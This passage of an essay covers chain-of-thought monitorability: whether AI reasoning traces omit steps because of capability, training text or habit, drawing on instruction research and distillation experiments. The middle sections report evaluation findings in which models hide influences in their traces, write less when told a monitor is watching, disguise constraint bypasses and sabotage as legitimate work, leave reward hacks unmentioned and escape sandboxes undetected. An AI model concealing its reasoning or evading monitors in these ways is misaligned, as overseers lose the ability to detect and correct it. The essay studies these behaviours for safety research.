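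In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, in which Wang, Pachocki and colleagues studied how each stage of development affects the two proxies. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improve no-CoT reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the trace. They call the proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

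The pretraining result supports the ability view, since it means a developer can make written reasoning less necessary just by training a better base model. The result for model-generated data fits this view less well, because that data is training text, so the text a model learns from seems to affect at least one of the two proxies. However, neither proxy directly measures step size or disclosure, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out every line.

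### Why better prediction may mean more silent reasoning

The algebra example of the previous section suggests why perplexity and no-CoT capability would move together. After 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, the author printed "x − 6 = 5" and left out the line in between. A network that can expand the bracket internally might give the printed line a probability of 0.79, while one that can't might give it 0.05. Their losses on that line are:

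−ln 0.79 = 0.24 and −ln 0.05 = 3.0

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it falls when a network gets better at filling such gaps without writing.

If this is part of the explanation, text with omitted steps does affect traces, but not in the way the previous section describes. The model learns from such text to do the steps silently, and its own traces become coarser because it no longer needs to write those steps. The two views would then describe different stages of the same process. This mechanism is plausible but not established.

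In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence and argues that improvements in base-model perplexity reliably increase how much work the later, fine-tuned models can do without verbalising it. Draganover also argues that architectural improvements can add to this effect, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation between models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of size, data and computing power, which tend to improve together. This may hardly matter for a forecast, because developers who pursue better pretraining will usually improve all of them.

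Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar explanation in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring traces is "progressively diminishing" and names three causes. Better pretraining makes models much smarter without verbalised reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other models and tools, many of which developers have to supervise. The last cause has more to do with training pressure than with ability.

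### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the clearest case so far of a model whose ability rose and whose monitorability fell. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability when it released the model. The card compares it with Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon in competition mathematics (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
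| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about the trace (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed an instruction about the trace (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a trace-only monitor caught when the model had orders to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first three rows measure ability. The last row measures monitorability, but only when the model is told to evade monitoring while answering multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI also ran the evaluation suite of Guan and colleagues, in which the model is not told to hide anything. Astra's traces scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, and the gap narrowed as traces got longer.

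Most of that gap came from Astra writing shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely disappeared in three of the tests, including one with impossible coding tasks. Under the ability view, we would expect this pattern from a model that needs to write less. The UK institute also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol, which people can generally follow but which contains more unclear phrases.

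One experiment in the card is hard to explain by ability alone. OpenAI instructed Astra to break into a decoy storage system and gave its traces to a monitor that could not see its actions. The monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was reading its trace, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote far less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no trace at all. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. Ability limited how much Astra could leave out, but Astra was equally capable in both conditions, so something else determined how much it left out.

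### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to capability. It found that Astra's control over its trace increased along with its capability without a chain of thought. It is "fairly confident" that training involved no significant grading of traces, and "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control.

Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, whereas control fell in the models OpenAI studied in March. This difference is hard to explain if control is a simple product of ability, because more training on correct answers should then have moved control in the same direction. OpenAI says it is still investigating.

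People outside the company first focused on the architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate that followed the release and notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to report on monitorability. According to press reports, Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer, which sends a token through some of its layers more than once before writing anything. In the earlier example, running all 100 layers twice would allow 100 dependent steps per pass and halve the minimum number of written tokens.

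Pachocki replied publicly that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This makes it unlikely that Astra does most of its reasoning in hidden loops. The loops may still have had some effect, since even a modest increase in depth can make some written steps unnecessary. The card's assurance about architecture covers control over the trace but not the ability to reason without a chain of thought, and two months later the lifecycle study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden traces.

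Training data has had less attention. OpenAI says its work on Astra's alignment included changing the composition of the pretraining data, and the lifecycle study links model-generated data to greater control. Recent web text also includes much discussion of how developers monitor traces, so a model could learn from it that someone is probably reading its traces. Nobody has published an experiment that isolates these effects in Astra, so training data remains only a possible cause.

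Accidental training on traces may also affect what a model writes down. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that, for some recent OpenAI models, the graders that helped set the reward could see the traces. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. But the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small Google training run in which the grader could see the trace. Over that run, the share of *reward hacks* (solutions that exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the trace, the share stayed about the same.

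Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its trace than any model current in October 2026. If ability alone determined control, we would expect the newest models to have the most. Ability is probably a large part of the explanation for Astra, but given these results, it is unlikely to be the only part.

### The UK institute's December report

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several developers before release, so its results depend less on the circumstances of one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site Ifeng gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out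 its reasoning. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

The September figure for Astra was 30.9 minutes, with a warning that *contamination* might have inflated it. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. It is an especially serious problem here because a model can produce a remembered answer without any reasoning, and the test would count that as silent reasoning on a hard problem. The increase is so large that some of it is probably real, but neither figure should be read as a precise measure of how much serial work Astra can do in one pass.

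The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. This supports the older finding that control gets harder as reasoning gets longer. The result applies to models given explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models control their reasoning in these ways in ordinary use.

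A third experiment concerned actions, not traces. Models tried to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

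0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. As with traces, hard misbehaviour was easier to detect than simple misbehaviour. Ifeng also reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What a model never needs to write

The serial-computation argument applies to the steps of a calculation but not to disclosures. In the example of the colleague's note, reading "it's 398" makes the model more likely to answer 398, and this takes no long chain of dependent steps. The model would give the same answer with or without the sentence "I'm relying on the note", so making the multiplication harder can't force the model to write it.

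The Astra card contains a real example, a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion. OpenAI changes the prompt, evidently by adding what a patient thinks, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its traces gave what looked like independent reasons for them. The gaps in most of the other tests closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but this one did not, even though Astra had room in those traces to mention the influence.

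Astra's final answers in the same test cited the added material more often than Sol's did, so Astra wasn't simply hiding the influence, and a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. Because Astra could acknowledge the influence in its answers, leaving it out of the trace looks like a habit about what to write in each place. Neither difficulty nor no-CoT capability explains the difference.

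A model can also sometimes act without needing to describe what it is doing. When Astra got around a restriction in the impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary modularisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. In a sabotage test, Astra followed instructions to run a model outside OpenAI's monitoring. It presented the change as a permitted test alongside its legitimate work, and a monitor with access to both trace and actions let it pass. The monitor could see the steps needed for the sabotage but had no honest account of their purpose, which Astra did not need to give in order to carry them out.

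Defenders of the ability view can reply that concealing a hint is a minor matter, and that the misbehaviour people fear most takes a lot of planning. The hidden mathematics problems support this reply, as does the rest of the same sabotage test, in which models almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see everything. In another test, Astra became worse at evading a trace-only monitor when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more chances to mention its secret task. But this last result depends on Astra's *propensity* to say more than it needs to, which training could change. The reasoning that a model has to write down also may not be the incriminating part. An agent might need to write out a long list of files and dependencies without ever having to explain why it wants them.

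Ability therefore sets the minimum a model must write in its trace, and habit determines what it adds. A weak model that can do only one step per pass has to write nearly every step, whatever its training text looked like. A model like Astra has to write much less, so more of what a monitor reads is there by habit. If the ability view is right that models will need to write less as they improve, the habits they learn from their training will matter more.

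## The view from instruction research that skipped steps are a normal result of learning

People also write fewer steps as they get better at a task. A pupil who has just learned about brackets writes out every line of an equation, while a mathematician may go straight from the question to the answer without anyone suspecting concealment. For about forty years, researchers on instruction have studied how much detail learners need at each stage and what happens to a step once they have mastered it. Their work suggests that a gap in a language model's trace can be a sign of successful learning. The ability view predicts many of the same gaps, but instruction research adds an account of how they arise and some advice on when teaching material should contain them.

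### Why full solutions help beginners

A *worked example* is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested whether students learn algebra better by studying such examples than by solving problems themselves. At the time, many teachers believed that practice was what mattered.

Sweller and Cooper's first experiment compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. The researchers had expected this because they thought that skill in algebra consists largely of *schemas*, remembered patterns that link a type of problem to the moves that solve it. In four further experiments, they gave some students worked examples to study instead of problems to solve. Those students needed less time, and afterwards they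 solved problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but only when the problems had the same structure as the examples.

Notes on the paper by Andy Matuschak identify it as apparently the first to propose the worked-example effect, and point out that it predates *cognitive load theory*, which became the standard explanation. According to the theory, working memory can hold only a few things at once. A beginner solving an unfamiliar equation has to keep hold of the goal, the current line and several moves that might help, which leaves little room for noticing the pattern. The theory calls the unavoidable difficulty of the material *intrinsic load* and the avoidable effort that comes from how a lesson presents it *extraneous load*. Learning suffers unless:

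intrinsic load + extraneous load ≤ working-memory capacity

A full solution lowers the extraneous load because the learner doesn't have to search for the next move. Nobody has a common unit for these quantities, so the inequality is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

The effect is fairly large on average. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 results from 55 studies, covering elementary school to university. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction for sample size is:

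g = (average score with worked examples − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average was 0.48. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a gain of almost 10 points.

Individual results vary widely, though. In a preliminary version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) found 185 effects ranging from −1.80 to 4.66, 41 of them negative. They attributed about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance, but none of the study features they tested explained it. A teacher can therefore expect full solutions to help, but can't be sure that they will help a particular class.

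### Fading the steps

A learner who only ever reads solutions may never learn to produce one. The traditional remedy is to follow each worked example with a similar problem to solve alone, but this takes the learner from every line of help to none. *Fading* makes the change gradual by removing steps from successive worked examples so that the learner supplies them. With equations that take four lines to solve, it could go like this:

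| Equation | Lines the example prints | Lines the learner supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 4(x + 3) = 2x + 26 | 4x + 12 = 2x + 26; 2x + 12 = 26; 2x = 14; x = 7 | None |
| 5(x + 2) = 3x + 18 | 5x + 10 = 3x + 18; 2x + 10 = 18; 2x = 8 | x = 4 |
| 3(x + 5) = x + 27 | 3x + 15 = x + 27; 2x + 15 = 27 | 2x = 12; x = 6 |
| 6(x + 1) = 4x + 16 | 6x + 6 = 4x + 16 | 2x + 6 = 16; 2x = 10; x = 5 |
| 7(x + 2) = 4x + 35 | None | 7x + 14 = 4x + 35; 3x + 14 = 35; 3x = 21; x = 7 |

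In the second equation, the learner sees the rest of the solution and only has to divide by 2. By the fifth, the learner is working alone. Researchers call this order *backward fading* because the last line is removed first. In *forward fading*, the learner would expand the bracket in the second equation and see the remaining lines already worked out.

Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson led much of the early work on the method. *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) compared fading with the traditional pairing of one example and one problem, first in a field experiment and then in a more controlled laboratory experiment. Fading improved *near transfer*, which is solving new problems with the same structure as the examples. The number of mistakes learners made while studying seemed to explain part of the difference. Fading did not reliably improve *far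 transfer*, which is applying the same principles to problems with a different structure.

Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues also compared the two directions in a 2002 paper, and got the best results from removing the last step first. A teacher's blog post, *Ed Research* (2011), gives a plausible reason: someone who has to supply the last line has little left to work out and can see where the solution is heading, while someone who has to supply the first line faces a huge range of possible moves. But in lessons on electrical circuits, forward fading produced more near transfer than backward fading. Renkl and Atkinson, with Cornelia Große, later found that the position of the missing steps mattered little, and that learners learned most about the principles behind whichever steps they had to supply. If this is right, fading works because of what learners do when they have to supply a missing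 step.

To improve far transfer, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) added *self-explanation prompts*, which ask the learner to say why a step is valid. In the first experiment in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, college students learned to solve probability word problems on a computer. Some students got example–problem pairs and others got backward fading, and half of each group also got prompts. Each prompt appeared beside a printed step with a list of principles of probability. The student chose the principle behind the step, and the program then showed the correct choice. A second experiment used the same program with high-school students. Across the two experiments, fading with prompts had medium to large effects on both near and far transfer and took no extra time. According to *Ed Research*, adding prompts improved both kinds of transfer compared with fading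 alone.

In their meta-analysis, Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less in studies that paired them with self-explanation prompts, and they suggest that the pairing may not be worthwhile. This may conflict less with Atkinson and colleagues' results than it seems to. The meta-analysis compares different studies, so those with prompts may have differed in other ways, while Atkinson and colleagues assigned prompts within a single design. The prompts also differ in how much effort they take. Choosing a principle from a list takes little, but typing one out may use up the working memory that the example was meant to free. Atkinson and colleagues explained some earlier failures this way.

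Both of these analyses measured performance on problems. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how well learners explain. The study divided 92 people learning calculus into three groups. One practised without explaining, another picked explanations from a menu, and the third wrote explanations and got feedback from a language model. All three groups learned. Writing explanations with feedback improved the quality of people's explanations on unfamiliar problems. So explaining a solution is a skill that can be trained in its own right, and a test of answers alone could miss the improvement.

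### When full detail stops helping

A solution that a beginner needs can be tedious for someone who already knows the method. In 2003 Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and Sweller made a stronger claim, that detailed guidance can make knowledgeable learners do worse than they would with less guidance. They called this the *expertise reversal effect*. According to cognitive load theory, it happens because unneeded steps add extraneous load. A learner who has a schema for expanding brackets still has to read the line that expands them, check it against what they know and set it aside.

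The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of one narrow kind of task, not professional mastery. A pupil can be an expert in this sense at expanding brackets and still be a beginner at factorising.

The evidence for the reversal is good. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies and nearly 6,000 people. With strong rather than weak support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did worse by 0.428. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, strong support would raise beginners' scores by about 10 points and lower advanced learners' scores by about 9. The effect was largest in higher education and weaker in languages and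 the humanities.

"Support" in these studies includes many kinds of help besides printed steps, so the figures don't isolate the effect of step size. There are also exceptions. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research in which worked examples of mathematical argument were especially useful to students who already knew more, possibly because they could tell which parts mattered. Extra detail that is redundant in a routine calculation may still be useful in an argument, where even a good student can overlook a reason.

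If the right amount of detail depends on the learner, a fixed schedule will remove steps too early for some people and too late for others. *Adaptive fading* removes a step only once the learner seems ready. For example, a learner gets two blank lines next time only after correctly supplying "x = 4". High-school students who learned circuit analysis with adaptive fading remembered more and applied what they learned to new problems better than students on a fixed schedule, without taking more time. *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Aleven and colleagues, 2010) also found that adaptive fading improved learning over fixed fading, in one laboratory experiment and one classroom experiment with tutoring software. Omitting a step therefore seems to help most after the learner has shown some mastery.

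### How a step disappears

In fading, a teacher removes steps, but people also drop steps on their own, as Stephen Blessing and John Anderson showed in *How People Learn to Skip Steps* (1996). They taught adults an artificial algebra with unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual letters and operations, so that even people who were good at ordinary algebra started as beginners. With practice, people began to skip lines that they had at first written out. Researchers have since given a version of this task to language models.

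A line missing from a written solution doesn't show whether the solver did the step mentally. *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes* (Blessing and Dronek, 2006) explains that Blessing and Anderson distinguished *overt* skipping from *covert* skipping. In overt skipping, a person stops writing the line but may still work it out mentally, while in covert skipping, the person no longer does the step even mentally.

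Anderson's wider theory of skill has an account of how a mental step can vanish. It describes a skill as a collection of rules, each with a condition and an action. For the equations above, two of them might be:

> If a number multiplies a bracket, expand the bracket.

> If x appears on both sides, subtract the smaller x term from both sides.

A beginner applies one rule, looks at the result and applies the other. When the two rules have fired one after the other many times, a process called *composition* merges them into a single rule that checks for both conditions at the start and goes directly to the final result. The new rule takes 4(x + 3) = 2x + 26 straight to 2x + 12 = 26. It never produces the line 4x + 12 = 2x + 26, so the person has no such line to write down. The merged rule can then merge with the next one. Carried to its end, the process gives one rule for every equation of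 the form a(x + b) = cx + d:

x = (d − ab) ÷ (a − c)

For the first equation this is (26 − 12) ÷ (4 − 2) = 7. A person who uses this rule and writes only "14 ÷ 2 = 7" gives a fairly complete account of what they did, although a beginner would find most of the solution missing.

Memory can replace the calculation altogether. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 often enough will just recall 408. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, note that when people find a new strategy for an arithmetic task, it often has fewer intermediate steps, and that a single act of recall often takes the place of several of them. Their own argument concerns the *power law of practice*, which relates the time T that a task takes to the number of times N that a person has done it:

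T = A × N^(−b)

Here A is the time for the first attempt and b sets how fast the person improves. If A is 20 seconds and b is 0.4, the tenth attempt takes about 8 seconds and the hundredth about 3. Delaney and colleagues argue that the law holds separately for each strategy, not for the task as a whole. On this account, a person gradually gets faster at the same steps and sometimes switches to a method that doesn't contain them.

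Counting the missing lines in a written solution can't show whether it faithfully records the solver's reasoning. The same written lines are incomplete if the solver expanded the bracket mentally, but accurate if the solver used a merged rule or a remembered answer.

### What people can say about a mastered skill

Psychologists often study thinking by asking people to think aloud, so they faced a version of the monitoring problem long before language models existed. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explain when such reports are trustworthy. People can report what passes through their short-term memory while they work. An unpractised step leaves an intermediate result there, such as "4x + 12", which the person can report. Once the step is automated, it no longer leaves an intermediate result, so the report omits it. By this argument, a sincere report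 includes fewer steps as the person's skill increases.

Ericsson and Simon also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Saying whatever comes to mind may slow people down, but it largely does not change the course of their thinking. Asking them to justify each step can change it, because they then have to look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered. A more detailed account is therefore not necessarily a more accurate record of how someone thought.

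Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) point out that as people learn a skill from examples, they stop looking at the examples and stop mentioning them when they think aloud. This is similar to the hint tests in the first section, in which models use a hint without mentioning it. Anderson and colleagues count the change as evidence that people have moved from copying examples to applying a rule. If they are right, the silence is accurate, because the example no longer plays a direct part. But Ericsson and Simon's argument allows another reading, in which people still recall the example but too quickly to notice. Silence fits both readings, so Anderson and colleagues needed the other evidence they had. In the hint tests, researchers avoid this ambiguity by changing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

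The same loss causes trouble when experts teach. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003) studied what they call the *expert blind spot* by asking 48 trainee teachers to judge how difficult various algebra problems would be for students. Trainees with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, which doesn't match students' actual results. The study shows that knowing a subject well can make it harder to see what a beginner finds hard. It didn't count omitted steps, so it supports only part of the usual claim about experts.

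Richard Clark, David Feldon and colleagues have studied omission more directly, and they are usually cited for the estimate that experts describing how they do a task leave out up to about 70% of what a learner needs. Researchers get such figures by comparing an expert's description with a fuller list, usually built from structured interviews with several experts. The percentage depends on the task and on how finely the researchers divide it. An expert who doesn't mention expanding a bracket has missed one step if the researchers count the expansion as a single step, but two if they count each multiplication. The estimate is a reasonable warning that experts omit a great deal, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the steps will be missing from a textbook or a model's trace.

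The research on people also supports the inheritance view. Experts write the textbooks and papers that models learn from, and they can't easily tell which steps their readers need. Many steps are missing from that text because the writers were skilled enough not to need them, and a model that learns from it may skip the same steps before it has comparable skill.

### The best case for coarse traces

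These findings can support a good argument for terse models. Skill consists partly of no longer needing certain steps. A model that reliably goes straight from 4(x + 3) = 2x + 26 to 2x = 14 has presumably learned something that a model writing four lines may not have. Requiring it to write the other lines would be unnecessary and could even make the trace less faithful, since a model that has merged the steps into one rule would have to make up intermediate lines that played no part in its answer.

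The omission also does little harm to a monitor that can expand brackets itself. The expertise reversal effect suggests that a knowledgeable reader may do better without the extra lines. Studies of this effect measured learning rather than the detection of misbehaviour, but a monitor reading thousands of traces could plausibly miss a strange remark among pages of routine arithmetic.

The argument also leads to a different prediction from the inheritance view. If gaps come from competence, a model should skip the steps it finds easy and write out the ones it finds hard, regardless of where its training text leaves gaps. Capable people do the same. A mathematician who solves ordinary equations in one line will write out every step when an equation contains an unfamiliar function. If models inherit their gaps, they should sometimes skip steps that they can't do, because the people who wrote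 the training text could do them.

The deletion experiments in *Mind the Gap* showed that gaps can do damage when they don't reflect competence. But the researchers deleted lines at random, whereas human authors mostly omit steps they find easy, and a teacher who fades an example chooses a step the learner is nearly ready to do. Random deletion is therefore the weakest kind of omission to test from the point of view of instruction research.

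This research suggests matching the detail in training text to the learner. A small or inexperienced model would get full solutions, and the steps would become larger as it improved. By analogy with expertise reversal, full detail should eventually stop helping and might start to hurt. There is little evidence from models so far. The repaired NuminaMath solutions in *Mind the Gap* helped Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, more than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised for mathematics. This difference fits the prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways. Both also improved, so the results show no reversal.

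### Where the analogy with models breaks down

In fading, a teacher removes lines from a written solution so that pupils learn to manage without them, until the printed steps are no longer needed. The tests measure whether pupils can solve new problems. A model's developer may want the same ability but also wants a record that a monitor can read, which fading was never meant to leave. Even strong evidence that fading improves performance would not show that it preserves monitorability. Chen and colleagues' measurement of how well people explain is closer to what a developer would need, and the improvement there came from practice at explaining.

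Pupils and models also do different work at a skipped step. In the second equation of the table, the example stops after "2x = 8", and the pupil gets credit for writing "x = 4" and may learn whether it is right. If a training text jumps from "5x + 10 = 3x + 18" to "2x = 8", next-token training in effect penalizes the model for supplying the missing step, as with the skipped bracket expansion earlier. The exercise that trained CoT-Bridge to write missing lines is closer to a faded example. Some training schedules for models remove steps gradually, as fading does, but they do so to move the work inside the network and don't ask the model to write the removed steps.

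Pretraining also lacks the check that makes adaptive fading work, because nothing ensures that a model is ready for a text before it is trained on it. A model can be trained on a research paper that skips many steps before it can do the algebra in a school textbook. Fine-tuning gives developers more control, but a fixed set of solutions is at best like a fixed fading schedule, and it falls short of that if the early solutions aren't complete.

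The explanation for expertise reversal may not apply to transformers at all. Redundant lines harm people's learning because they take up limited working memory. A transformer can attend to thousands of earlier tokens at once, and an extra line gives it another place to store a result. Long traces may still contain distractions and mistakes, but a theory about human working memory gives no reason to expect full detail to harm a capable model as it harms a capable student.

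It is also easier to find out how a person reached a step than how a model did. If a pupil writes "2x = 14" straight after the question, a teacher can ask how they got there. An expert can usually reconstruct the missing line, and being unable to do so is informative too. Timing is another clue, because someone who still works out the step mentally tends to take longer than someone who no longer does. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers however large the jump, so the time it takes to write "2x = 14" doesn't show whether it worked out the missing line.

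A monitor can ask a model about a step it left out. For a step of a calculation this may be enough, because the monitor can check the line the model supplies. The answer to "why did you change the test?" is harder to check, because the model writes it afterwards and a convincing reason may have had nothing to do with the original decision. People have this difficulty too, as Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining implies. Instruction research is most informative about skipped calculations, where teacher and pupil can agree on what the missing line should be, and much less informative about undisclosed influences and motives.

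Finally, the detail in a classroom example should match the knowledge of the student who reads it, but a trace is written by a model and read by a monitor, which may know considerably less. A weaker monitor may need steps that an advanced model can safely skip to follow the argument, just as a beginner needs lines that bore an expert. If the expertise reversal research applies to monitoring at all, it implies that the step size should suit the monitor. A model that writes only what it needs for itself will tend to move away from that step size as it improves.

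## Do models copy the step size of the reasoning they are trained on?

If models inherit gaps from their training text, they should omit the same kinds of lines the text omits. On the other two views, they should omit only lines they don't need.

To test this directly, researchers could train some models on reasoning with large steps and others on reasoning with small steps, then compare the steps the models write. Researchers have run similar experiments many times, because developers want small models that reason well and are cheap to run, but most recorded only whether the answers were right.

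### Teaching a model to skip

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked at what their models wrote. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the smaller phi-3-mini on three tasks whose solutions divide into clear steps. The first was a version of Blessing and Anderson's artificial algebra, and the second was digit-by-digit addition. In the third, the model had to work out which way it was facing after a list of turns from a given starting direction.

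In ordinary notation, one of the algebra problems is A × B × x × C − D ÷ F = 0. The full solution has four lines:

> A × B × x × C = D ÷ F
>
> A × B × x = D ÷ F ÷ C
>
> B × x = D ÷ F ÷ C ÷ A
>
> x = D ÷ F ÷ C ÷ A ÷ B

A two-line solution prints only the first and the last.

The team first trained a model on full solutions, with a prompt that gave the number of steps ("Solve it in 4 steps"). They then asked it to solve the same training problems in one or two steps fewer. They kept the answers that were correct and short enough, added them to the full solutions, and trained again, repeating this process for five rounds. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the accumulated solutions without mentioning the number of steps. This last model is the relevant test of whether models copy the step size of their training text, because its prompt doesn't request brevity.

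At the start of the loop, Llama 2 nearly always wrote the requested number of algebra steps, but when it had to drop one, it got only 8% of the answers right. The loop built on those correct solutions, about 430 in all, and by the end more than 90% of the shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, a model that had seen only full solutions rarely wrote fewer steps on request, so the researchers had to make some shorter examples for it by merging or deleting lines.

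The table compares Llama 2 trained only on full solutions with the fresh model from the fifth round, on problems like those in training.

| Task | Average steps, full solutions only | Average steps, after five rounds | Accuracy, full solutions only | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 3.19 | 2.43 | 99.87% | 99.80% |
| Addition | 2.86 | 1.46 | 100% | 99.17% |
| Directions | 7.01 | 6.45 | 100% | 100% |

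Models pick up coarser steps from training text, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training did not reward brevity, although the researchers had chosen the text partly because it was short. On somewhat harder algebra problems, with more variables than the model had seen, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 90.7% while the average number of steps fell from 4.8 to 4.1.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate whether the model skips steps because its training text did or because it no longer needs them. The model's own shortcuts entered the training set only if they led to correct answers, so it mostly learned to omit steps it could already do without. This is closer to adaptive fading than to learning from a textbook. The hand-made shortcuts are more like a textbook, because people chose which steps to omit. Training on those without any further rounds cut Llama 2's average from 2.86 to 2.72 steps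 in addition and from 7.01 to 6.28 in directions. This is a little imitation, and the amount also depends on how many such examples the researchers mixed in.

Models trained only on full solutions also left steps out when solving unfamiliar, longer algebra problems, and they often got those problems wrong. This fits none of the three views. The models had no gaps to copy and hadn't mastered the missing steps, so a gap can evidently also be a failure to generalise.

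### Long teachers and short teachers

Later work mostly uses distillation, where the teacher's traces can be made longer or shorter. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, built a whole range of teachers by averaging the weights of two related 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers concisely:

teacher weights = λ × concise model + (1 − λ) × reasoning model

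The mixed models work, and their traces get steadily shorter as λ rises. Lan and colleagues trained two students of about 3 billion parameters on each teacher's solutions to problems from the same mathematics collection. In the table, length is the teacher's average on a standard set of 500 problems, and accuracy is each student's average over seven benchmarks.

| λ | Teacher's tokens per problem | Qwen2.5 student's accuracy | Llama 3.2 student's accuracy |
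|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,133 | 32.3% | 27.7% |
| 0.2 | 2,141 | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| 0.4 | 1,192 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.6 | 612 | 39.1% | 32.7% |
| 0.8 | 575 | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 516 | 37.8% | 30.7% |

The length of the students' own traces also changed smoothly with λ. This is good evidence that students copy how much their teacher writes. Ability is a poor explanation, since the same student wrote more or less depending on its teacher. If a student wrote only what it needed, its traces should have been about the same length with every teacher.

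But a shorter solution can have steps of the same size. The paper prints each teacher's solution to one easy problem, in which 20 bacteria double every 3 minutes for 15 minutes. The reasoning model divides 15 by 3, doubles 20 five times to get 640, repeats the calculation with a formula, checks the formula, lists the population at each clock time and checks 2⁵ once more. The concise model writes that 15 ÷ 3 = 5 and 20 × 2⁵ = 20 × 32 = 640. It leaves out the rechecking but keeps every step a reader needs. A student that copied the concise teacher perfectly would write far less, but its steps would be about as small as before. We can't tell from the length figures how much of the difference on harder problems is also rechecking.

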